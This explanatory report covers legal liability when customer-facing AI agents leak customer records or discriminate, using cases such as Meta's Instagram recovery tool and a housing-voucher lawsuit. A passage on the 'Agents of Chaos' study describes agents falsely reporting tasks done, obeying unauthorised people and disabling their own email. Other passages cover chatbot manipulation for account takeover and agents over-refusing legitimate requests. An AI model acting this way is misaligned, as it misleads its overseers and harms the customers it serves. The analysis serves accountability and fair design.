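# When customer-facing AI agents leak records or discriminate: liability and remedies

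## What a customer-facing AI agent is and who runs it

A customer-facing AI agent is an AI system that talks to a company's customers and can look things up or act for the company. It might change a booking, refund a purchase, or tell someone whether they qualify for a home, a loan or a job. To do this, it needs access to records about people, and sometimes a rule for choosing between them. An agent can show one customer's file to another or turn people away on grounds the law forbids.

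The term "agent" has no settled definition. For *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community, who identified the features that matter for liability: how far the system runs without a person's approval, whether it plans its own steps, and whether it can take actions rather than only produce text. Most such agents combine a large language model with tools. The model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it chooses the next step. The tools are ordinary code that searches a database or changes an entry in it.

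Estimates of how many companies run such agents depend on what is counted. In a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, 9% said that their organisation was scaling agents in service operations, the category closest to customer service (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Salesforce, which sells these agents, reports that 66% of customer service organisations use them. Its survey covered only people who work in customer service and counted any use, so the two figures don't really conflict. The lower one is the better guide to how many companies in general have gone past a trial.

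### One request, followed through

A hypothetical letting company has 20,000 tenants. Its AI agent can open any tenant's file and tells about 1,000 applicants a month whether they qualify for a flat. A tenant, Sarah Evans, writes that she has changed banks and wants her rent to come out of the new account.

Software combines her message with instructions that the company wrote in advance and sends both to the language model. The instructions, which the customer usually can't see, cover what the agent is for, what it may do, and what it must check before it opens a file. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a search for tenants named Sarah Evans. Ordinary code runs the search and returns the result to the model as more text. The cycle repeats as the agent asks for a postcode, opens the file, replaces the bank details, and confirms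 the change. Researchers test agents on this loop. In tau-bench, the customer-support test that *J-tau* (2026) adapts for Japanese, one language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent has to resolve the request through conversation and tool calls while following the company's policy.

An agent's text instructions can greatly change how it acts. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to act on a named record, such as a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two records matched the name. The search displayed one record and reported that there were two. When the instructions stated only the agent's role, the models acted on the displayed record in 54% of runs. Adding one line that limited action to what the customer's words authorised reduced this to 9%. However, the line also made most of the models much slower to act when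 only one record existed and caution was unnecessary.

The search results matter at least as much. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer to tau-bench's online shop, with the same name and zip code as the customer making the request. When the lookup returned this namesake first, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Some of the 20,000 tenants will also share a name, and if the other Sarah Evans comes up first, our tenant could start paying another woman's rent. When the lookup asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, the agents' success rate stayed close to what it was without the namesake, at least for honest customers who knew their street.

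The customer service checks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treat telling customers what is in their own booking as normal service, but opening a customer's account based on a name alone as a violation.

A copy of the conversation remains after it ends. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide to agents, *Agentic artificial intelligence*, in February 2026. *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports the guide as saying that an agent can hold personal data in its short-term context, in long-term stores and in technical logs, and that the company needs rules on what it keeps in each, why and for how long. Even if the letting company protects its tenant database well, Sarah Evans's bank details may still be in a log.

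### Scripted chatbots and human clerks

A scripted chatbot follows a prewritten tree of questions and answers. A patient tester can go through every branch, but can't do this with an agent. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, uses the term "agents" for systems that pursue goals, plan steps, gather information from several sources and act with little or no human intervention.

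One consequence is that a customer's choice of words can change what happens to a record, in ways that are hard to predict from the company's instructions. When Zhao and colleagues had the customer falsely add that only one reservation matched, the share of runs in which the models acted rose from 65% to 78%, even though the search result showed otherwise. When the customer falsely said that a record was empty (for example, that an employee whose account was to be removed had no projects), the share fell from 67% to 28%.

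In practice, many companies give their agents limited autonomy, somewhere between following a script and acting freely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found fixed workflows in 16 of 20 case studies, and 68% of the deployed agents in its survey ran fewer than 10 steps before a person had to step in. Models have improved a great deal since, so companies may now allow more autonomy. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the agent resolved some standard service chats on its own, and human staff could take over. Takeovers preserved service quality when the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, but worked less well once the customer was already angry.

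Like a human clerk, a customer-facing AI agent opens files and applies rules, and can get both wrong. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the UK regulator holds a business responsible for its agent as it would for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A clerk makes mistakes one customer at a time, where colleagues can overhear, and the clerk at the next desk may not make the same ones. An agent holds many conversations at once under the same instructions, so a bad rule applies to every applicant from the day the company switches the agent on. However, the agent leaves a transcript, while a clerk on the telephone may leave no record. Customers may also not know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* advises businesses to consider labelling the agent where the difference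 might affect people's decisions.

### Who builds it, who runs it, and who is on the other end

The letting company almost certainly built its agent with other companies' products. IMDA's working group listed nine kinds of actor, including separate suppliers of tools and of the software that coordinates an agent's steps. Five of these roles are enough for most disputes, and one company can fill more than one.

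| Party | In the letting example | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that makes the underlying language model | Training, the model's general habits, built-in safeguards, terms of use | Little about how a particular landlord uses the model |
| Vendor | The software firm that builds the model into a lettings product and sells it to landlords | Which tools the agent has, how its searches work, where a person must approve a step | The product's design, and its logs if the contract allows |
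| Deployer | The letting company | Which files the agent can open or change, who qualifies for a flat, when staff review a decision | Its own records and transcripts, but not the inside of the model |
| Customer | A tenant or an applicant | Their own messages | Their own side of the conversation |
| Outsider | A guarantor whose details are in a tenant's file, or a stranger posing as a tenant | Nothing inside the system | Normally nothing |

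The outsider can suffer the harm or cause it. The guarantor never chose to deal with an agent but may still be harmed by the company's decision to use one. Economists call this an externality.

IMDA's group observed that developers have the most power over a model's basic behaviour but know the least about where it ends up, while deployers know the use and its risks but cannot change the model. Better models solve only part of the problem. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, never acted when the search reported a second matching record. But when the search returned only the first match with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

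The proof of that result is simple. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether the database has one Sarah Evans or two, the agent must be equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. It can be careful only by questioning everyone, every time. So the agent can still open the wrong tenant's file even if the developer supplies a better model, because the fault is in a search that the vendor wrote or the deployer set up.

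The deployer also has some control over what the agent can do and access. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, notes in *Data protection and privacy risks* that with many agents, the organisation can set which actions they may take and which information they may access. It tells organisations not to give an agent access to data just because the data might be useful one day. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. The letting company could limit its agent to the file of the tenant who has logged in, but it has chosen to give the agent access to all 20,000 files.

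Data protection law instead classifies the parties as controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, or processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. The letting company is the controller of its tenants' files. The vendor will usually be a processor. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* reports the Spanish authority's view that a service which processes personal data to make an agent work is typically a processor. By the same reasoning, the developer could also be a processor if the text of each conversation passes through its servers. These roles depend on what a company does with the data, so a vendor that started to use tenants' conversations for its own purposes would be hard to describe as only a processor.

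### How one agent causes both harms

Suppose the agent gives Sarah Evans's address and arrears to a former partner who knows her name and date of birth. That is a data breach even though nobody hacked the system, because the term covers losing, altering, disclosing or accessing personal data without authority. Changing the bank details on the wrong Sarah Evans's file is also a breach, even if nobody outside the company has read anything.

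Suppose the agent opens the right applicant's file, reveals nothing to anyone else, and tells her that she does not qualify. Any harm then comes from the criteria. Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability, as when the agent asks for an extra deposit from applicants who mention a wheelchair. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, suppose the company tells its agent to count only wages as income, and this excludes 90 of the 100 applicants who live mainly on disability benefits and 270 of the other 900. The rule never mentions disability, but it turns away 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the company would have to justify that gap.

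An AI agent leaks records when it gives the wrong person access to them, and it discriminates when it applies the wrong criteria to people. Fixing one problem generally doesn't fix the other. An agent that checks identity perfectly can still unfairly reject a rental applicant because her income comes from disability benefits, and giving it a fair income rule wouldn't stop it from disclosing a tenant's address to her former partner.

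Data problems and discrimination sometimes overlap. If an agent can read a tenant's medical notes while it assesses her application for a larger flat, that access may lead to disparate treatment. Blocking access to the notes would help, but perhaps not enough, since the ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive facts that nobody gave them. Errors in matching records can also affect decisions. If the agent confuses applicants with namesakes who owe rent, it will wrongly refuse people more often when they come from communities where many families share a few surnames.

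Whether the company must pay for any of this can depend on fault. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A tenant who sues in negligence must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a provable loss of a foreseeable kind. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If the company never tested its search with two tenants of the same name, she may well win under either rule. The choice of rule matters more if the vendor tested for namesakes, the company checked identities, and the agent still opened the wrong file. The tenant would then probably bear the loss herself in negligence, while strict liability would make someone else pay. IMDA's group thought such cases were a real possibility with agents but could not agree on the remedy. Some members objected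 that strict liability would treat a firm that had invested in testing the same as one that had not. Others replied that the careful firm also knew agents were unpredictable when it deployed one.

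## How agents disclose or hand over customers' records

Some leaks from customer-facing agents happen because a language model misjudges whom to trust or what to reveal. Others come from security failures that predate language models, such as a database with no password. If the same records would have leaked had the company used an ordinary web form instead of an agent, the fault isn't specific to AI, and the company will struggle to argue that the leak was unforeseeable. Most of the well-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 seem to be of this second kind. Failures specific to AI show up mainly in laboratory tests.

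### Acting without proof of identity

Someone who has lost access to an account can't prove who they are by logging in. Companies usually send a reset link to an email address already on the account, since only the owner should be able to read messages sent there. An agent that handles these requests can give the account to someone else if nothing prevents it from sending the link to a different address.

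Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had good reasons to automate account support. Complaints to Michigan's attorney general about social media lockouts rose from 50 in 2022 to 185 in 2023, and many of the people locked out had struggled to get help from the company (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User Accounts*, 2024). AI seemed to be helping. Meta reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% (*Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025). In March 2026, it launched an AI support assistant that would reset passwords, resolve account problems "from start to finish", and usually answer in under five seconds (Meta, 2026).

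By 17 April, strangers were using Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. They asked for a password reset and supplied their own email address. The system sent a reset link to that address, when it should have compared the address with the one on the account and rejected the request. The stranger could then choose a new password and log in. The attack failed if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

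Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, 44 days after it began. The company reported 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. The true number of hijacked accounts may be lower, because some of those supposed outsiders may have been the owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* gives the same caveat for the total. The count excludes anyone whose password a stranger reset but whose two-factor authentication kept the stranger out.

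Meta didn't know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. They could have seen dates of birth, phone numbers, linked services and direct messages, so the breach also exposed people who had only written to a hijacked account. Some of the hackers wanted the usernames themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) reported their boast that the short names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. The accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force were hacked around the same time, although Meta disputes that the White House account was hacked this way.

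Meta and the press disagree about what went wrong. Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had skipped the email check. A spokesperson repeated to the technology site Gizmodo that the AI agent was not the cause (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*). The journalists who covered the attack described a chatbot that followed the hackers' instructions. 404 Media headlined the first report *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that hackers had repeatedly tricked the chatbot. The two versions also differ on a small factual point. The press reported that the bot added the hacker's address to the account before sending a code, while Meta's letter describes only a link sent to an address that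 wasn't on the account.

Both versions can be true, and Meta's explains more. A chatbot that grants every stranger's request does little harm if the code behind it blocks links to unknown addresses. Without that code, even a stricter chatbot would have been unsafe, because a hacker could have started new conversations until one worked. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, similarly thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that makes it depart from its instructions. He thought the error was connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process.

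Meta's explanation does little to show that it took reasonable care. The company built the recovery system, connected the AI tool to it and offered the result to the public, so it has no separate vendor or deployer to blame. If the bug worked as Meta described, one test with an address that wasn't on the account should have revealed it.

Human support staff might also have handed over the Instagram accounts that Meta's AI chatbot gave to hackers. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that human staff can be talked into the same mistake. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argues that a human agent would have verified the requester first, but it also recalls that thieves used to steal these usernames by bribing phone company employees. The AI tool did make attempts easier, because anyone could use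 it at any hour and get an answer in seconds, with no employee to notice repeated odd requests.

It may also have made the damage harder to undo. Users told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human after losing their accounts. Meta's spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web relays reports that more users lost their accounts the next day. In its letter of 5 June, Meta said it had switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and added a new security check to every account at risk. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

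### Mixing customers' records

An agent can also leak other customers' records to a customer who has proved her identity. Business software often keeps many customers' data in one system and labels each entry to show whose it is. When a customer opens a page of invoices, the program fetches only the entries with her label. An agent needs the same restriction on every search it makes. Without it, an innocent question can bring back another customer's accounts.

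Sage, a British company that sells accounting software to small businesses, seems to have had a similar leak in January 2025. Landymore's *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records* repeats an account that a source gave The Register, a technology news site. A customer asked Sage Copilot, the company's AI assistant, for a list of recent invoices, and the answer drew on other customers' accounts as well as the customer's own. The customer reported it, and Sage took the assistant offline for several hours.

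Sage called it a "minor issue". Its spokesperson said that the assistant had shown "unrelated business information to a very small number of customers" but denied that it had exposed any invoices or leaked sensitive information. That leaves open whether the customers saw dates, amounts or names from someone else's transactions. A competitor can learn a good deal from a list of transactions, even without the invoices. The list may also contain personal data, since many small businesses are one person trading under their own name.

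The evidence on both sides is thin, because one account comes from an unnamed source and the other from a company with an interest in playing the matter down. The issue did not delay the product for long. *Sage expands UK's SMB access to AI financial assistant* (Knowles, 2025) reported that by 29 January the company was offering Copilot to more small and medium-sized businesses in the UK.

Landymore attributes such mishaps to the difficulty of controlling AI models and to the data they absorb in training, pick up in conversations or receive from the companies that use them. Training probably did not cause this leak, since an assistant would normally get recent invoices through a live search. The search is the more likely cause, and whether the failure was specific to AI depends on what was supposed to restrict the search to the customer's own records. If ordinary code was supposed to add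 the customer's label and failed, a web page could have leaked the same entries. If Sage relied on the language model to write each search and include the label, the failure was specific to AI, because a model that includes the label in 9,999 searches may still omit it from the next one. Sage has not explained which of these happened.

The company's remedy is the same either way. Once Sarah Evans logs in, the letting company from the earlier example should use code that the model can't alter to add her account number to every search, rather than rely on the agent to show her only her own rent account. A badly written search then returns too little data rather than too much.

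### Leaving transcripts open

Companies tend to keep transcripts of their agents' conversations to check service quality or to train the next version. The transcripts can leak even if the agent made no mistakes.

In early 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases from the AI chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, the American appliance repair business. They had no password or encryption. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), they held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, with customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and details of their appliances and repairs. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended. Fowler reported this, and someone secured them shortly afterwards.

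The files had no password, so nobody had to deceive an agent, or even speak to one, to reach them. Wharton treats the exposure as a familiar kind of misconfiguration, made worse by the habit of logging every interaction. Fowler's discovery shows that outsiders could reach the files, but it doesn't show that criminals did.

AI still affected how much data could be exposed. A web form for booking a washing machine repair collects an address and a preferred date. A voice agent records whatever the customer says, including details that no form would collect, and a recording of someone's voice may help a fraudster imitate it. If the letting company's tenants explain late rent by describing an illness or a divorce, its transcripts could become more sensitive than its tenant database, even though the company never meant to collect those details. (Whether a vendor may record such calls is a separate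 legal dispute.) The cheapest protection is to delete transcripts once there's no longer a reason to keep them. With a 30-day limit, an intruder would find a month of conversations rather than several years' worth.

Wharton pairs Sears with an incident at the consultancy McKinsey, which involved an internal assistant called Lilli rather than a customer-facing agent. The security firm CodeWall set an AI agent to attack Lilli, and in less than two hours the agent reached 46.5 million chat messages through a well-known type of flaw. McKinsey found no evidence that client data had gone further than this test. The same database held 95 sets of instructions that controlled how Lilli behaved, and the attacking agent could have rewritten them, which few ordinary data breaches allow. If the letting company stored its agent's instructions with its transcripts, an intruder might not need to copy the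 tenants' files. The intruder could instead change an instruction so that the agent collected or disclosed tenants' details until someone noticed.

### Breaking in through the vendor

A company can secure its own systems and still lose customers' records through the vendor that supplies its agent. The agent needs standing permission to look things up in the company's database. This permission is usually an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. A vendor with hundreds of clients holds hundreds of these tokens, which makes it a better target than any single client.

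Salesloft, an American company, sells a chat agent called Drift for business websites. An intruder stole the tokens that connected Drift to its clients' customer databases at Salesforce and used them from about 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy records in bulk. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The agent and its language model did not have to malfunction, because the requests appeared to Salesforce's systems to come from Drift, which had permission to make them.

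The intruder seems to have been looking mainly for passwords and keys that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the clients, found 104 of its access tokens in the copied data and replaced them. It told its customers to treat anything they had shared with its support team through that system as compromised. Customers who had typed a password into a support ticket were therefore at risk from a break-in at a company they had probably never heard of.

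This is an ordinary failure under the web-form test, because any connected product can have its credentials stolen. But an agent that is supposed to answer any question is more useful the more it can read, so its vendor has a commercial reason to ask for wide access. A product that only books meetings needs access only to a calendar. A token limited to reading that day's open enquiries would have been much less useful to a thief.

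Paradox.ai supplies McDonald's restaurants with Olivia, a chatbot that takes job applicants through the first steps of hiring. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account that still had an easily guessed default password. The system also did not check whether the account was allowed to see other applicants' conversations, so they could open those too. They concluded from the way the system numbered its records that they could access about 64 million of them.

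Carroll and Curry opened only a handful of records to confirm the flaw, and Paradox.ai said that they had seen the details of five applicants. Headlines about 64 million leaked applications were exaggerated, because that figure counts what a criminal could have taken rather than what anybody is known to have seen. The difference matters a great deal when victims go to court. The company admitted that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed it, and it fixed the flaws within about a day of the report.

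An applicant for a job at McDonald's couldn't choose a different chatbot or check Paradox.ai's password security, and the restaurant probably couldn't check it either.

### Volunteering too much

An agent can reveal information it should have withheld even when the customer is verified, the search is properly restricted and the vendor is secure. Suppose Sarah Evans asks a letting company's AI agent why the company hasn't yet approved her guarantor. The agent, which is allowed to open her file, replies that the guarantor missed two loan payments last year. Sarah was entitled to know that the check had failed, but not to learn about the guarantor's debts.

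This failure is specific to AI. A web form shows only the fields a programmer chose, but a language model composes its reply from the whole search result and decides in each conversation which of the retrieved information to disclose. Clerks make the same kind of decision and sometimes disclose too much, but a company can train a clerk once and expect the lesson to hold. A model may withhold information in one conversation and reveal it in the next because the customer phrased the question differently.

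*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested agents on realistic sales and service tasks using mock company databases. The agents also received plain requests, with no trickery, for information a careful employee would refuse to give, such as other customers' private details or internal company information. Without special instructions, the agents almost never refused.

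Telling the agents to protect confidential information made them refuse more often, but it frequently made them worse at their ordinary work too. They already struggled with that work. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when a single message contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask the customer for missing details. Caution probably hurts performance because an agent should confirm a customer's address when she wants to check where her parcel is going, but shouldn't give it to a stranger. An instruction to guard addresses will block some requests of both kinds unless the agent can reliably tell who is asking and why.

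An agent can disclose sensitive details without being asked for them. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) tested models on everyday tasks, such as writing a message on a user's behalf, and gave them background files containing information the recipient shouldn't see. Even when instructed to respect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in the message in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%.

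Those models are very old, so the percentages should not be applied to an agent installed today. The namesake tests by Zhao and colleagues are a better guide to current models, although they measured whether agents changed the right record, not whether they kept information private. They suggest that current models handle a risk well when it is apparent from the information they have, and that the remaining danger comes from facts the model never receives, such as the guarantor's objection to anyone discussing his debts.

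In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and almost unlimited control of their own computers. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who had no authority over them, and could be fooled by someone impersonating their owner. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without reliably checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A company that asks its agent to delete a misdirected file should therefore check for itself that the file is gone.

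The study shows that such failures can happen, but the letting company can't use it to estimate how often they will. The researchers were looking for faults and reported the most telling cases, and their agents could rewrite their own instructions, which hardly any business would let a customer service agent do. Some attacks also failed. Agents refused to help fake an email and resisted at least one attempt at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues thought their agents could manage well-defined tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when a situation was beyond them and their owner should take over. That weakness matters in customer service because difficult requests can look like easy ones.

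Even a low error rate can produce many improper disclosures. If the 20,000 tenants each contact the agent twice a month and it reveals too much in one conversation out of 1,000, it will make 40 improper disclosures a month. Suppose a stricter instruction cuts that to four but also makes the agent refuse 2% of legitimate requests. Staff would then have to deal with about 800 refused requests a month, and the company would be paying for much of the work it bought the agent to avoid, even though most of the benefit would go to the tenants and guarantors.

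The company can avoid some of this trade-off by limiting the data the agent receives. If the guarantor check returns only "approved" or "not approved", Sarah cannot learn about the guarantor's missed payments from the agent however she words her question, and the agent can answer her freely without a warning about confidentiality. This works when the company can predict which facts a task requires. It works less well for the open-ended complaints that made an agent attractive in the first place, because the relevant fact might be anywhere in the file.

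## How agents come to treat customers unequally

Hiding a guarantor's debts from an agent protects his privacy, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the agent rejects under a bad rule. An employee may have written that rule, a program may have learned it from past decisions, or the language model may have picked it up in training. Some customers also get worse service without being refused. Written rules are the easiest to prove because they produce the same answer every time.

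### Writing the rule in

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent a flat in Wheeling, a suburb north-west of Chicago, and to pay part of the rent with a housing choice voucher, a federal subsidy for people on low incomes. Recipients can use it outside designated affordable housing, as The Daily Northwestern explains. The AI leasing agent on the landlord's website told her the landlord wouldn't accept the voucher. Richardson, who is Black, complained to Open Communities, a fair housing charity in nearby Evanston.

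The charity investigated for more than six months. Open Communities (2024) reports that it looked into AI statements rejecting vouchers at more than 100 properties of the landlord, Harbor Group, which had about 55,000 flats. In September 2023, the charity and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the vendor that supplied the agent. They alleged that the companies had programmed the agent to detect voucher holders and announce a blanket ban on vouchers.

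Illinois forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, as WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* points out. The federal Fair Housing Act doesn't list source of income as a protected trait, so the federal claim depended on race. Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023).

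Those shares alone don't show how much harder the ban hit Black applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 300 are Black and 60 hold vouchers. If 85% of the voucher holders are Black, the ban excludes 51 of the 300 Black applicants (17%) and 9 of the other 700 (1.3%). The ban is then about 13 times as likely to exclude a Black applicant as any other applicant, even though it affects only 6% of all applicants and never mentions race.

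The companies settled within four months. Judge Sara Ellis signed the consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to, on 23 January 2024, according to Law360's *Harbor Group International*. Harbor Group promised not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to fair housing training for its staff and two years of monitoring, during which it would report voucher applications and refusals in eight states to the charity. Evanston Now quotes PERQ's promise not to supply any client with an agent that broke the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders. Both companies would work with the charity on what the agent should answer instead.

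The defendants admitted nothing, kept any payment confidential and said they had settled only to avoid further legal costs. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the ban was illegal. PERQ's promise may matter more than Harbor Group's, because it also protects people who apply to landlords that nobody sued.

The same fault could have occurred without AI, since a preprogrammed refusal doesn't need a language model and leasing staff with the same policy would also have turned Richardson away. But staff might have made exceptions or worded their refusals differently, while the agent put the ban in writing for anyone who asked. Today a company could add or remove such a ban by editing one line of its agent's instructions.

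### Learning from past decisions

Sometimes nobody wrote the rule that makes an agent treat customers unequally, so deleting a line won't fix it. An agent that tells applicants whether they qualify may only be passing on the result from a separate program, which scores applicants by how closely they resemble people the company accepted before. If those past decisions were unfair, the program can repeat the unfairness without using anyone's race, because it can rely on a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that tends to go with a protected trait.

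Suppose the letting company's staff decided on 1,000 applicants, half white and half Black, who could all afford the rent. The staff accepted 80% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants. The company then trains a program on these decisions, removing race from the data but leaving in the postcode.

| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Accepted by staff | Acceptance rate |
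|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 320 white, 50 Black | 74% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 80 white, 200 Black | 56% |

The program learns to give applicants from the north a score of 74 and those from the south 56. If the company accepts everyone who scores above 60, it refuses everyone from the south, which includes 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones. Its staff had refused 50% and 20%, so the gap has doubled from 30 percentage points to 60. In addition, 100 white applicants have lost out because of where they live.

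Employment gaps can work the same way. If a company rarely hired people who had spent a year out of work, a program trained on its decisions will probably reject them too. Many of those people were raising children or recovering from an illness, so the program would disadvantage women and disabled people.

Some proxies also carry useful information. A long gap in employment may mean that an applicant's skills are out of date, which an employer could reasonably want to know. It would be fairer for the letting company to train its program on which tenants paid their rent rather than on whom its staff accepted, but it has no payment records for the people it turned away. More accurate predictions don't necessarily solve the problem either. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite research on credit markets in which machine learning improved predictions but increased the disparities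 between racial groups. Applicants have already sued over such software, including SafeRent's for tenant screening and Workday's for hiring.

### Reacting to places, names and dialects

A language model that judges applications directly may rely on a proxy for traits such as race or sex, even if the company uses no separate score. Researchers test for this reliance by giving a model two versions of the same application that differ only in a cue to the applicant's race, sex or background.

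In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had turned down. They gave the models each application twice, once with data on its real neighbourhood and once with data on a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

Three of the four models refused the minority version more often than the white version. The average gap was 12 percentage points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where the model refused 54.7% of the original applications but only 34.0% of the white versions. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions. However, when it refused both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of the minority versions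 and 8% of the white ones, and applicants can do less about "other" than about a specific reason such as debt.

These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share but didn't include a credit score, so the models had little else to base their decisions on. A lender could leave out the minority share, which is more reliable than telling the models to ignore it. That instruction cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but slightly widened the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama to act as a fair lending examiner, its gap rose to 14.1 points.

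Tests that vary applicants' names give very different results. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

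Llama-3.1-8B showed the strongest preference for Black names, but it also penalised minority neighbourhoods most in the mortgage test. A company that tested it only with names would have misidentified which group was at a disadvantage. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports more generally that different cues for one racial group can change the size and even the direction of the measured gap.

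Some apparent gaps are only noise. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage, and found little consistent disparity apart from a small disadvantage for white men's names in hiring. An earlier draft wrongly reported a substantial disparity because it compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, but six random numbers tend to spread out more than two. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so even a fair model would give a ratio of about 2.25.

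Other tests may be too simple to reveal a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models told not to discriminate treated simple job applications almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even though the instructions against bias were still in place. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, which is still unequal treatment.

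Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the internal signals that open models use to represent race and sex. The edits kept every gap below 2.5 points and did little damage to the models' general abilities. The letting company couldn't edit a model it rents this way, so it would have to ask the developer to do it or choose a vendor that runs an open model.

A group can also do well in one decision and badly in another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The men's estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average, while differences between racial groups were less consistent. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name,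 title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

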